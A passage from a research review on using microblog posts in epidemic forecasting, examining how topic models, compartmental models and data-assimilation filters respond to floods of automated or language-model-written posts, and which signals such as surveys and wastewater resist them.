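Most posts by political bots would have fallen into series that the Australian model dropped, but automated adverts might not have. The five series that passed at every lag included neutral tweets about work and about shopping. An automated advert for a nursing job with "PPE supplied", or for a box of masks, would have matched the search terms and could easily have been counted in one of these series. Job adverts were the most common kind of automated post in the 2018 San Diego data.

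Case bulletins are harder to assess. Only the positive series in the topic they fit best passed at every lag, and most bulletins are neutral. But the sentiment program often mislabelled tweets, so some bulletins would have entered the positive series anyway.

### When a flood enters the training data

So far the flood has arrived after training. If it arrives earlier, LDA may give it a topic of its own. Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, tested this with MALLET, the program that Lamsal and colleagues also used. They added the same 100 words of Latin filler text to some of the news articles in a collection, then counted how many topics the Latin took over:

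| Share of articles with the Latin text | 20 topics | 80 topics | 320 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |

The figures are averages over several runs. They suggest that with 18 topics, a flood of about 3,000 posts, or 1% of the Australian tweets, would usually not get its own topic, while one of 30,000 probably would. The comparison is rough because tweets are much shorter than news articles and an automated tweet may contain only the repeated text.

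The forecaster would do best if the flood formed a separate topic. That topic's series would be close to zero except during the flood, so it would probably fail the Granger test, and she would lose only one of her 18 topics. But if the flood coincided with a rise in cases, the series might pass. Removing exact copies before training, as Lamsal and colleagues did, also makes repeated text less likely to get its own topic.

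Schofield and colleagues conclude that LDA can isolate repeated text if it has enough topics and the repeated text uses distinctive language. Posts by language models may have neither repeated text nor distinctive language. The Australian version of LDA used only nouns, and "Fever since Tuesday, still waiting for my test" contains the same nouns whether a patient or a program wrote it.

Splitting posts by topic gives no protection if the automated posts have roughly the usual mix of themes, as they may when a language model writes about the pandemic in general. If someone instead prompts the model for 2,000 complaints about empty supermarket shelves, most could fall in a single series. A person who wanted to raise the forecast could pick a theme from the published list of series that predict cases.

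A flood of automated posts that arrives after training can't get its own topic, because LDA assigns every new post to an existing topic. Drinkall and colleagues used a method on Reddit that discards posts unlike any established group. It might catch a flood of strange adverts, but it would not catch convincing complaints about a fever.

### Topic models built for illness

Some topic models are designed specifically to detect illness, which should make adverts and political posts less likely to affect the count. In *Improving topic modeling performance on social media through semantic relationships*, Xin, Grabowska and colleagues (2025) limited a topic model to certain types of medical terms to find topics in which people reported their own health problems.

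Paul and Dredze (2014), in *Discovering Health Topics in Social Media Using Topic Models*, gave a fuller account of their earlier model ATAM, which assigns each tweet to one ailment. In "damn flu, home with a fever watching TV", for example, "flu" and "fever" belong to an ailment, "home" and "TV" to an ordinary topic, and "damn" to neither. In simplified form, the probability of a word is

$$p(w) = 0.8\,B(w) + 0.2\,\big[(1-\pi)\,T(w) + \pi\,A(w)\big]$$

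$B$ describes common background words, $T$ the tweet's ordinary topics and $A$ its ailment, while $\pi$ is the ailment's share of the non-background words. Each ailment has separate lists of symptoms, treatments and general words. The model's priors come from articles on the medical website WebMD, so an ailment is less likely to form around words unrelated to illness.

Much of the protection against bots comes before the topic model runs. Paul and Dredze used a classifier to look for tweets about the writer's own health, and removed every tweet with a link because such tweets were almost always irrelevant. That would exclude most adverts and news feeds. The remaining 144 million tweets gave these correlations with US flu-like illness:

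| Weekly count | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | Both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAM's flu ailment | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| LDA's first flu topic | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| LDA's second flu topic | −0.42 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Tweets with "influenza" | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

ATAM was more consistent than LDA but no better than counting a single word among the filtered tweets. Choosing topics by their past performance is risky. A forecaster who picked the first LDA topic because it worked in 2011–12 would have had a nearly useless count the following year.

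*Syndromic Surveillance of Flu on Twitter Using Weakly Supervised Temporal Topic Models*, by Chen, Hossain and colleagues, explains how HFSTM tracks each user's state of health. With each new tweet, the user either stays in the previous state or moves to another with a certain probability. A tweet that doesn't mention flu can therefore count as infected if the tweets around it suggest illness.

The researchers warn that if the data contain many tweets about a popular event, such as a football match, the model's three states may describe the event instead of the flu. A flood of automated posts could have the same effect. The researchers' improved version, HFSTM-A, starts with a list of 230 words related to illness and is more likely to use those words when it estimates a user's state. This allowed them to expand the vocabulary to 2,739 words without losing much accuracy.

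HFSTM-A predicted flu cases in South America better than keyword counts. In 2014, its root mean squared error was 599 cases, compared with 871 for keywords. But the researchers had first removed bots, spammers and retweets. They tested the model on artificial data with extra background words, but not on floods of posts about illness.

A user's history could still be a useful defence. HFSTM-A's forecasts use counts of words in each state, so an account that posts about a fever 50 times adds the words from all 50 posts. A forecaster could instead count how many users move from healthy or exposed to infected, and the same account would add at most one for each apparent illness. The forecaster could also ignore accounts without earlier healthy posts. To get past both rules, someone would need many accounts with believable histories. Language models make these easier to create, but it still takes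 time.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Culotta came closest to testing whether topic splitting withstands automated floods in 2010. He collected 1,000 irrelevant messages containing words such as "flu" and "headache", mostly from news services, and added between 0 and 100,000 copies to five weeks of real data. He then ran models he had already trained. The mean squared error was 0.077 with keywords, 0.035 when he weighted each message by its probability of reporting illness, and 0.023 when he removed messages with a probability below 0.5. All three methods failed at 100,000 extra messages. He did not test topic splitting itself, and language models can now write spam that looks much less like news.

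A new experiment should compare forecasts from past cases alone with forecasts that add the total post count, a classifier's count of illness posts, or topic-sentiment series. As a control, it should also test forecasts that add the same posts divided at random into 54 series. A flood would spread almost evenly over the random series, so any protection that topics provide should show up as a difference from this control.

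The researchers would choose the topics, series and weights using only data from before the test period. They would then add floods of 50, 500 and 2,000 posts on many different days, including days when cases were rising, falling and flat. The error formula gives a prediction for each kind of flood:

| Added posts | Expected error with topic series |
|---|---|
| Political posts | Close to zero if the model dropped the political series |
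| Job adverts | Larger than with the total if the work series has a high weight |
| Language-model posts with the usual mix of themes | About the same as with the total |
| Language-model posts on the theme with the highest weight | Much larger than with the total |

The flood's effect is the difference between forecasts made with and without the added posts. Reported cases are still needed to check accuracy, because a model that ignored posts altogether would be unaffected by any flood. Topic splitting would pass if it reduced the error from floods that the researchers had not designed around its weights, and if its forecasts without a flood were at least as accurate as those based on the total number of posts.

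A second part of the experiment should use real bots. Researchers could label the most active accounts by hand, as *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015) did for 1,000 accounts that used geotags, then remove the bots' posts and repeat the forecasts. They would need to keep the topics fixed, because retraining LDA without the bots might change the forecast simply by changing the topics. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* (Hecking and Leydesdorff, 2018) found that removing a small fraction of 6,638 descriptions of research impact could change LDA's topics considerably. To measure that effect, the researchers could remove an equal number of random human posts and retrain LDA.

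Lamsal and colleagues did not publish the weights in their models, but anyone who refits the models could, without collecting new tweets, add up the weights for each series and compare each sum with the sum for the total count. If the sum for the shopping series were ten times as large, a flood of shopping posts would distort the split forecast ten times as much as the forecast from the total count.

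## What social signals add to epidemiological models

Regression models such as ARIMAX find patterns in past numbers without describing how a disease spreads. Epidemiologists often start instead from a compartmental model, which moves people between states such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Posts can improve this kind of model too, but how much a flood of automated posts can distort its forecasts depends on which part of the model uses them.

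### How a compartmental model works

The simplest version, SIR, divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$), and updates the three numbers every day:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - \beta\frac{S_t I_t}{N}, \qquad I_{t+1} = I_t + \beta\frac{S_t I_t}{N} - \gamma I_t, \qquad R_{t+1} = R_t + \gamma I_t$$

Here $\beta$ is not a regression weight but the transmission rate, the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of infected people who recover each day. Take a town of 100,000 with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, where 1,000 people are infected and 20,000 are already immune:

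| Day | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered | New infections | New recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 316 | 200 |
| 1 | 78,684 | 1,116 | 20,200 | 351 | 223 |
| 2 | 78,333 | 1,244 | 20,423 | 390 | 249 |
| 3 | 77,943 | 1,385 | 20,672 | | |

The number of infected people grows until only 50,000 people are still susceptible, because new infections then equal recoveries (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The model can therefore predict a peak while cases are still rising, which an autoregressive model fitted to a growing epidemic cannot do.

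But the forecast depends on how many people are infected and how much contact people have, and nobody measures either directly. If 2,000 people are infected today instead of 1,000, the model should predict 632 new infections tomorrow, not 316. If 1,000 are infected but people halve their contacts, $\beta$ falls to 0.2 and new infections to 158, fewer than the 200 recoveries, so the epidemic starts to shrink. *A data-driven model for influenza transmission incorporating media effects* notes that traditional models keep rates such as $\beta$ fixed throughout an outbreak, although people change their behaviour, as when they wore masks and travelled less during the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004.

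Posts could help with both problems, since people write about being ill and about staying at home. A forecaster can use them to set a model's initial number of infected people, correct that number as the epidemic goes on, or adjust the transmission rate.

### Tweets as a starting point

Zhang, Perra and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting seasonal influenza fusing digital indicators and a mechanistic disease model*, used tweets to estimate where flu had already spread early in the season. Their model divides countries into areas around transport hubs, 582 of them in the United States, and runs a compartmental model in each. Simulated travellers and commuters carry the virus between areas. Official flu data did not show how many people were ill in each area, so the researchers estimated it from geotagged tweets:

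$$I_k = Y\,\alpha_k \sum_l R_l^2\, n_{k,l}$$

In this formula, $n_{k,l}$ is the number of tweets in area $k$ that contain keyword $l$, and $R_l^2$ measures how well that keyword had followed official flu figures. The factor $\alpha_k$ is the number of residents per Twitter user, and $Y$ converts tweets into infections. Suppose a city has 200 residents per user and a weighted total of 10 flu tweets, while a rural area has 1,000 residents per user and a weighted total of 2. The estimate for both is $2{,}000\,Y$.

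Nobody knew the right value of $Y$, so Zhang and colleagues tried 58,000 combinations of $Y$, the reproduction number, the infectious period and the share of people already immune. They ran each combination 500 times, for a total of 29 million simulated epidemics. Every week they based the forecast on the combinations that best matched the official figures so far.

This design protects well against floods of automated posts. If they double the count everywhere, halving $Y$ gives exactly the same starting point, and the halved value will match the official figures better. A flood after the starting weeks has no effect. A flood in one city during those weeks would still distort the forecasts somewhat, because the simulations would begin with too many infections there, and no value of $Y$ can correct how infections are distributed between cities.

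The researchers forecast two flu seasons in the United States, Italy and Spain. Six weeks before the US peak of 2014–15, half of the simulations they had kept predicted the peak within a week of its true date, and three weeks before it, 86% did. Spain's mild 2015–16 season was much harder to forecast, with only 8% of simulations that close six weeks ahead and 54% one week ahead.

Zhang and colleagues made the US forecasts in real time for a competition run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is fairly strong evidence that the whole system worked. But they never ran the model without tweets, so the forecasts are weak evidence that tweets helped. The model might have worked just as well if it had started with infections distributed in proportion to population.

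### Correcting the estimate every day

A starting estimate goes out of date, so many forecasters use a filter, a method that corrects the model whenever new data arrive. A particle filter runs many copies of the model, each with a different number of infections and transmission rate. It weights each copy by how well it predicted the new data, then duplicates copies with high weights and drops those with low weights.

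In *Social Media Surveillance for Outbreak Projection via Transmission Models*, Safarishahrbijari and Osgood (2019) ran 1,000 copies of a transmission model in a particle filter to forecast swine flu in the Canadian provinces of Manitoba and Quebec in autumn 2009. Despite the title, their online data were Google searches, not posts, though the filter could use post counts in the same way.

The researchers' model simulated the spread of fear as well as infection. Scared people could frighten others, and some withdrew from contact. The filter compared confirmed cases with the number of newly infected people, and searches with the number of newly scared people. It multiplied the two likelihoods to weight each copy of the model, so a copy with a likelihood of 0.2 for the cases and 0.1 for the searches got a weight of 0.02. The researchers assumed that searches were noisier than cases, which gave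 the searches less influence.

After 30 days the filter stopped receiving data, and the researchers compared its forecast with the cases that followed. A lower score means a smaller error:

| Data in the filter | Manitoba | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Searches alone | 2,896,092 | 437,577,329 |
| Cases alone | 604,749 | 3,544,611 |
| Cases and searches | 361 | 17,386 |

Adding searches appears to have reduced the error score by more than 99%, but this figure can't be taken at face value because the forecasts from cases alone were extremely poor. Safarishahrbijari and Osgood had let five of the model's quantities drift at random, and they think this probably made its estimates diverge quickly. The searches may have helped mainly by stabilizing the model. A comparison with a simple autoregressive forecast would have shown whether the combined model was good.

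Because most posts come from people who aren't ill, it is still sensible for the model to separate fear from infection. But this separation also means that thousands of alarmed automated posts could lower the forecast of infections, because they would raise the estimate of how many people are scared, and scared people avoid contact in the model.

### Posts as a measure of behaviour

*Tweet Analysis for Enhancement of COVID-19 Epidemic Simulation* used tweets to predict when transmission would change. The researchers used an SEIR model, which adds a state for people who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. They took two sets of reproduction numbers from Japan's winter wave of 2020–21, one for the growing phase and one for the declining phase. To simulate the spring wave, they only had to decide when to switch between them.

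A group of neural networks predicted the switching dates from the weekly growth of cases and tweets. The networks used no data after 22 April 2021, and the simulation ran until 30 June. This makes the test cleaner than the Australian ARIMAX experiment, which probably used tweets from the days it was forecasting.

| Tweets added to past cases | Predicted peak of the wave | Predicted start of the next rise | RMSE (cases) |
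|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 days early | 28.0 days early | 2,378 |
| All COVID-19 tweets | 7.8 days early | 21.7 days early | 1,360 |
| Tweets about case figures | 13.4 days early | 26.4 days early | 2,051 |
| Tweets about symptoms | 17.4 days early | 27.7 days early | 2,479 |

Counting all COVID-19 tweets reduced the error by 43%, whereas counting only symptom tweets increased it slightly. The total count more likely helped by reflecting how seriously people were taking the epidemic than by revealing hidden infections, because symptom tweets should have been better at revealing those. Cases began to fall 10 days after January's emergency declaration but 20 days after April's, and the researchers suggest that people had grown tired of restrictions.

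However, the test covers one wave with two turning points, so luck could explain much of the difference. Even the best version predicted the peak about eight days too early. If infections grow by 5% a day, a forecast that ends the growth eight days early predicts a peak about a third too low.

Other models change the transmission rate continuously. Kim, Fast and Markuzon (2019), in *Incorporating media data into a model of infectious disease transmission*, used the weekly number of news articles about swine flu in Mexico City, assuming that people protect themselves more when coverage increases. Bondesan, Vecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics*, used the sentiment of Italian tweets from the first COVID-19 wave. They describe public opinion by a number $m$ from −1 (nobody sees a need for protection) to 1 (everyone does), which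 determines the effective reproduction number:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,(1-m)^2\,\frac{S}{N}$$

If opinion moves from −1 to 0, the factor $(1-m)^2$ falls from 4 to 1, so transmission drops by three-quarters.

Bondesan and colleagues calculated $m$ as a mixture of Twitter sentiment and a component that rises with the number of infections. Their model fitted reported infections after 10 March 2020 best when Twitter sentiment had an average weight of about 17%. This weight doesn't measure how much tweets improved a forecast, because the researchers chose a new weight for each three-day window using the same infections that the model was supposed to explain. Italy had also just gone into lockdown, and they acknowledge that the data can't separate voluntary caution from the effect of the law.

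Even with a weight of 17% on sentiment, automated posts could badly distort the forecast. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and automated posts in favour of precautions raise average sentiment by 0.5. Then $m$ rises by 0.085, and $(1-m)^2$ falls from 0.25 to 0.172. If each infected person was infecting 1.2 others, the model now puts that number at 0.83 and predicts that a growing epidemic will die out.

*Tweets vs Pathogen Spread* (2025) models awareness and disease as two linked epidemics. It fits the model separately to each US state, and the resulting immunity parameters closely follow the states' ranking by Twitter activity. This correlation between states doesn't show that tweet counts would improve a forecast of next week's cases.

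### How much posts add to recent official figures

Simmie, Thapen and Hankin (2015), in *DEFENDER*, describe software that followed 46 symptoms in geotagged tweets from England and Wales. Because they tracked symptoms rather than one known disease, they had no transmission or recovery rates to put into a compartmental model such as SIR. Instead, they used a regression on past cases and up to four symptom counts.

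For flu-like illness, vomiting, diarrhoea and gastroenteritis, adding tweets reduced the average error in estimating current doctor visits by 37%, from 13.05 to 8.20. The model with tweets was the most accurate of seven in 55% of the combinations of place and illness, compared with 10% for the model that used only past cases.

Two details make the 37% less convincing. The official figures were weekly, and Simmie and colleagues drew straight lines between them to get daily values, so most of the daily values they tested were not real observations. And when they replaced the tweet count with its average over a week, the error rose to 17.24, worse than with no tweets, although such light smoothing should not remove a real signal of illness.

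Researchers also borrowed the idea that travellers carry disease from compartmental models. They counted the users who tweeted from two towns on the same day, and used this to estimate how many people with symptoms would arrive in each town. For example, if 20 of 1,000 users in one town report a cough and 50 people usually travel to the next, one person with a cough should arrive. Including these estimates reduced the error of week-ahead forecasts by 5.8%, but the models were forecasting the number of symptom tweets, not the number of patients.

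The clearest evidence that tweets improve forecasts based on official data still comes from Paul and colleagues, who used them to reduce the error of US flu forecasts by 17 to 30%. The improvement depends on the reporting delay. In week 10 of a season, the latest official figure is for week 9, but tweets from week 10 are already available. A forecast for week 12 is therefore three weeks ahead of the official data but only two weeks ahead of the tweets. With tweets, forecasts three weeks ahead had an average error of 0.46 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.49 for forecasts two weeks ahead without them.

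The latest official figure is also provisional. The CDC's first figure for a week differed from the final one by 0.137 points on average. After five weeks of corrections, the difference was 0.048. Much of the benefit of tweets came from making up for these early errors, so a health authority that publishes nearly complete figures every day would gain much less from them.

Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, measured the maximum improvement in forecasts from filling in the missing week of data. They started with a strong, partly compartmental flu model that used no internet data. A second version filled in the missing week with an estimate from Google searches. A third used the true figure for that week, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

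Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a forecast gives more probability to values close to the truth. Over five seasons, in the country as a whole and ten regions, the averages were:

| Information about the missing week | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.368 |
| Estimate from searches | 0.402 |
| True value | 0.442 |

Search data provided a little under half of the possible gain. In a CDC competition, that improvement would have been roughly the difference between seventh place and first. But the limit of 0.442 applies to any source that only fills in this model's missing week, including a perfect count of sick people's posts. Even the true value for that week hardly improved forecasts of when the season would peak and how high.

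Adding search data also made some short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when flu usually rises fastest. Osthus and colleagues treated the search estimate exactly like an official figure, so the model could not give it less weight.

### Why McDonald and colleagues' test is stricter

Most microblog studies test a signal on data researchers downloaded long after the epidemic. McDonald and colleagues tried to recreate the data a forecaster would have had on each day from June to December 2020. They predicted COVID-19 cases 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions and refitted their models every day to the previous 21 days of data.

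For each date, the researchers used the figures available on that date. Signals from insurance claims arrived three to five days late and changed for weeks afterwards as more claims came in. When the researchers repeated the test with the final figures, the results looked up to 10% better than they would have been in practice. Two claims signals meant to measure the same thing performed almost equally on the final figures, but one was clearly worse on the figures available at the time.

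They also replaced each signal with random noise to check whether any extra input would have improved the forecasts. The noise brought essentially no improvement, so the gains came from the signals themselves.

The gains were consistent but modest. Even the best models were only about 20% more accurate than repeating the latest figure, and only about 10% more accurate at three weeks. Each signal helped most when its recent movements matched subsequent changes in cases. That connection was strongest while cases were falling and weakest while they were rising, so a signal's performance in quiet months is a poor guide to its value at the start of a wave.

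The Google signal, which counted searches about losing smell or taste, was the only one that clearly helped when cases were rising. It was also the only one that did not get the strict test. McDonald and colleagues used its final values without any delay, although Google published them at least a week late in 2020. They argue that the delay was avoidable, which is fair for a future system, but a forecaster at the time would not have had that early warning.

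To test posts this strictly, researchers would have to save each day's count on the day itself, because later deletions change the archive.

### A small weight limits floods but delays warnings

A filter doesn't have to treat posts like official figures. Yang (2014) explains that an ensemble Kalman filter, another way to correct a running model, weighs the model's estimate against the observation according to how uncertain each one is. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) describes it as a much cheaper alternative to particle filters. For a single number, the correction is

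$$\text{new estimate} = m + K(z - m), \qquad K = \frac{V_m}{V_m + V_z}$$

where $m$ is now the model's estimate of current infections, $z$ is the estimate from posts, and $V_m$ and $V_z$ are their variances. Suppose the model estimates 1,000 infections with a standard deviation of 100, and the estimate from posts has a standard deviation of 300. Then $K$ is 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000), or 0.1, and posts get a tenth of the weight.

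The forecaster can also reject any estimate from posts that is too far from the model's. A common limit is three standard deviations of the difference between the two, which is about 950 infections here. The table shows the effect of both rules on one day:

| Event | True infections | Estimate from posts | With a weight of 0.1 | With the limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large flood | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
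| Small flood | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Real rise | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Sudden real outbreak | 2,200 | 2,200 | 1,120 | 1,000 |

A large flood of automated posts causes an error of 2,000 infections. The small weight reduces this error to 200, and the limit removes it. But the same rules also make the forecast miss most of a real rise in infections and all of a sudden outbreak.

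If infections stay at 1,600 and the weight stays at 0.1, the filter needs about seven daily corrections to close half of the gap. By then the first official cases may have arrived, in which case the posts no longer provide an early warning. A flood of posts that lasts a week shifts the estimate in the same way. Without the limit, seven days of posts that point to 3,000 infections would push the estimate above 2,000.

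The weight also depends on the model's uncertainty. Early in an epidemic, the model's standard deviation might be 300 instead of 100, which raises $K$ to 0.5. The large flood would then add 1,000 false infections. Posts therefore have the most influence when forecasters know least. An accurate warning would be most useful at that stage, but forecasters would also find it hardest to recognise a false one.

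### Signals that bots on a microblog cannot swell

A second source of data can help a forecaster tell whether a flood of posts reflects an outbreak. One of McDonald and colleagues' five signals came from an online survey run with Facebook, which estimated how many people knew someone ill in their local community. The survey results arrived after two days and hardly ever changed afterward. This signal improved forecasts three weeks ahead more than any of the others.

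Automated posts on X about having a fever would not add answers to a symptom survey. However, someone could still submit false answers, and frightening news might make people notice more illness around them. Because the survey asks about symptoms, its results can also mix COVID-19 cases with flu cases, as counts of posts do.

Wastewater measurements are harder to manipulate than microblog posts because automated accounts can't change the amount of virus in sewage. Many infected people shed traces of the virus, which laboratories can measure whether or not those people see a doctor or post anything. However, rain dilutes sewage, and people shed different amounts of virus. The measurements also show only infection, so they can't replace posts as a measure of fear or caution.

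These signals would help even a forecaster who prefers posts for their speed. For the sudden outbreak in the table, she could hold back the estimate of 2,200 for two days and accept it if the survey figure also rises, rather than reject it outright. She would lose two days of warning, but software would have to distort both the survey and the post count to produce a false alarm.
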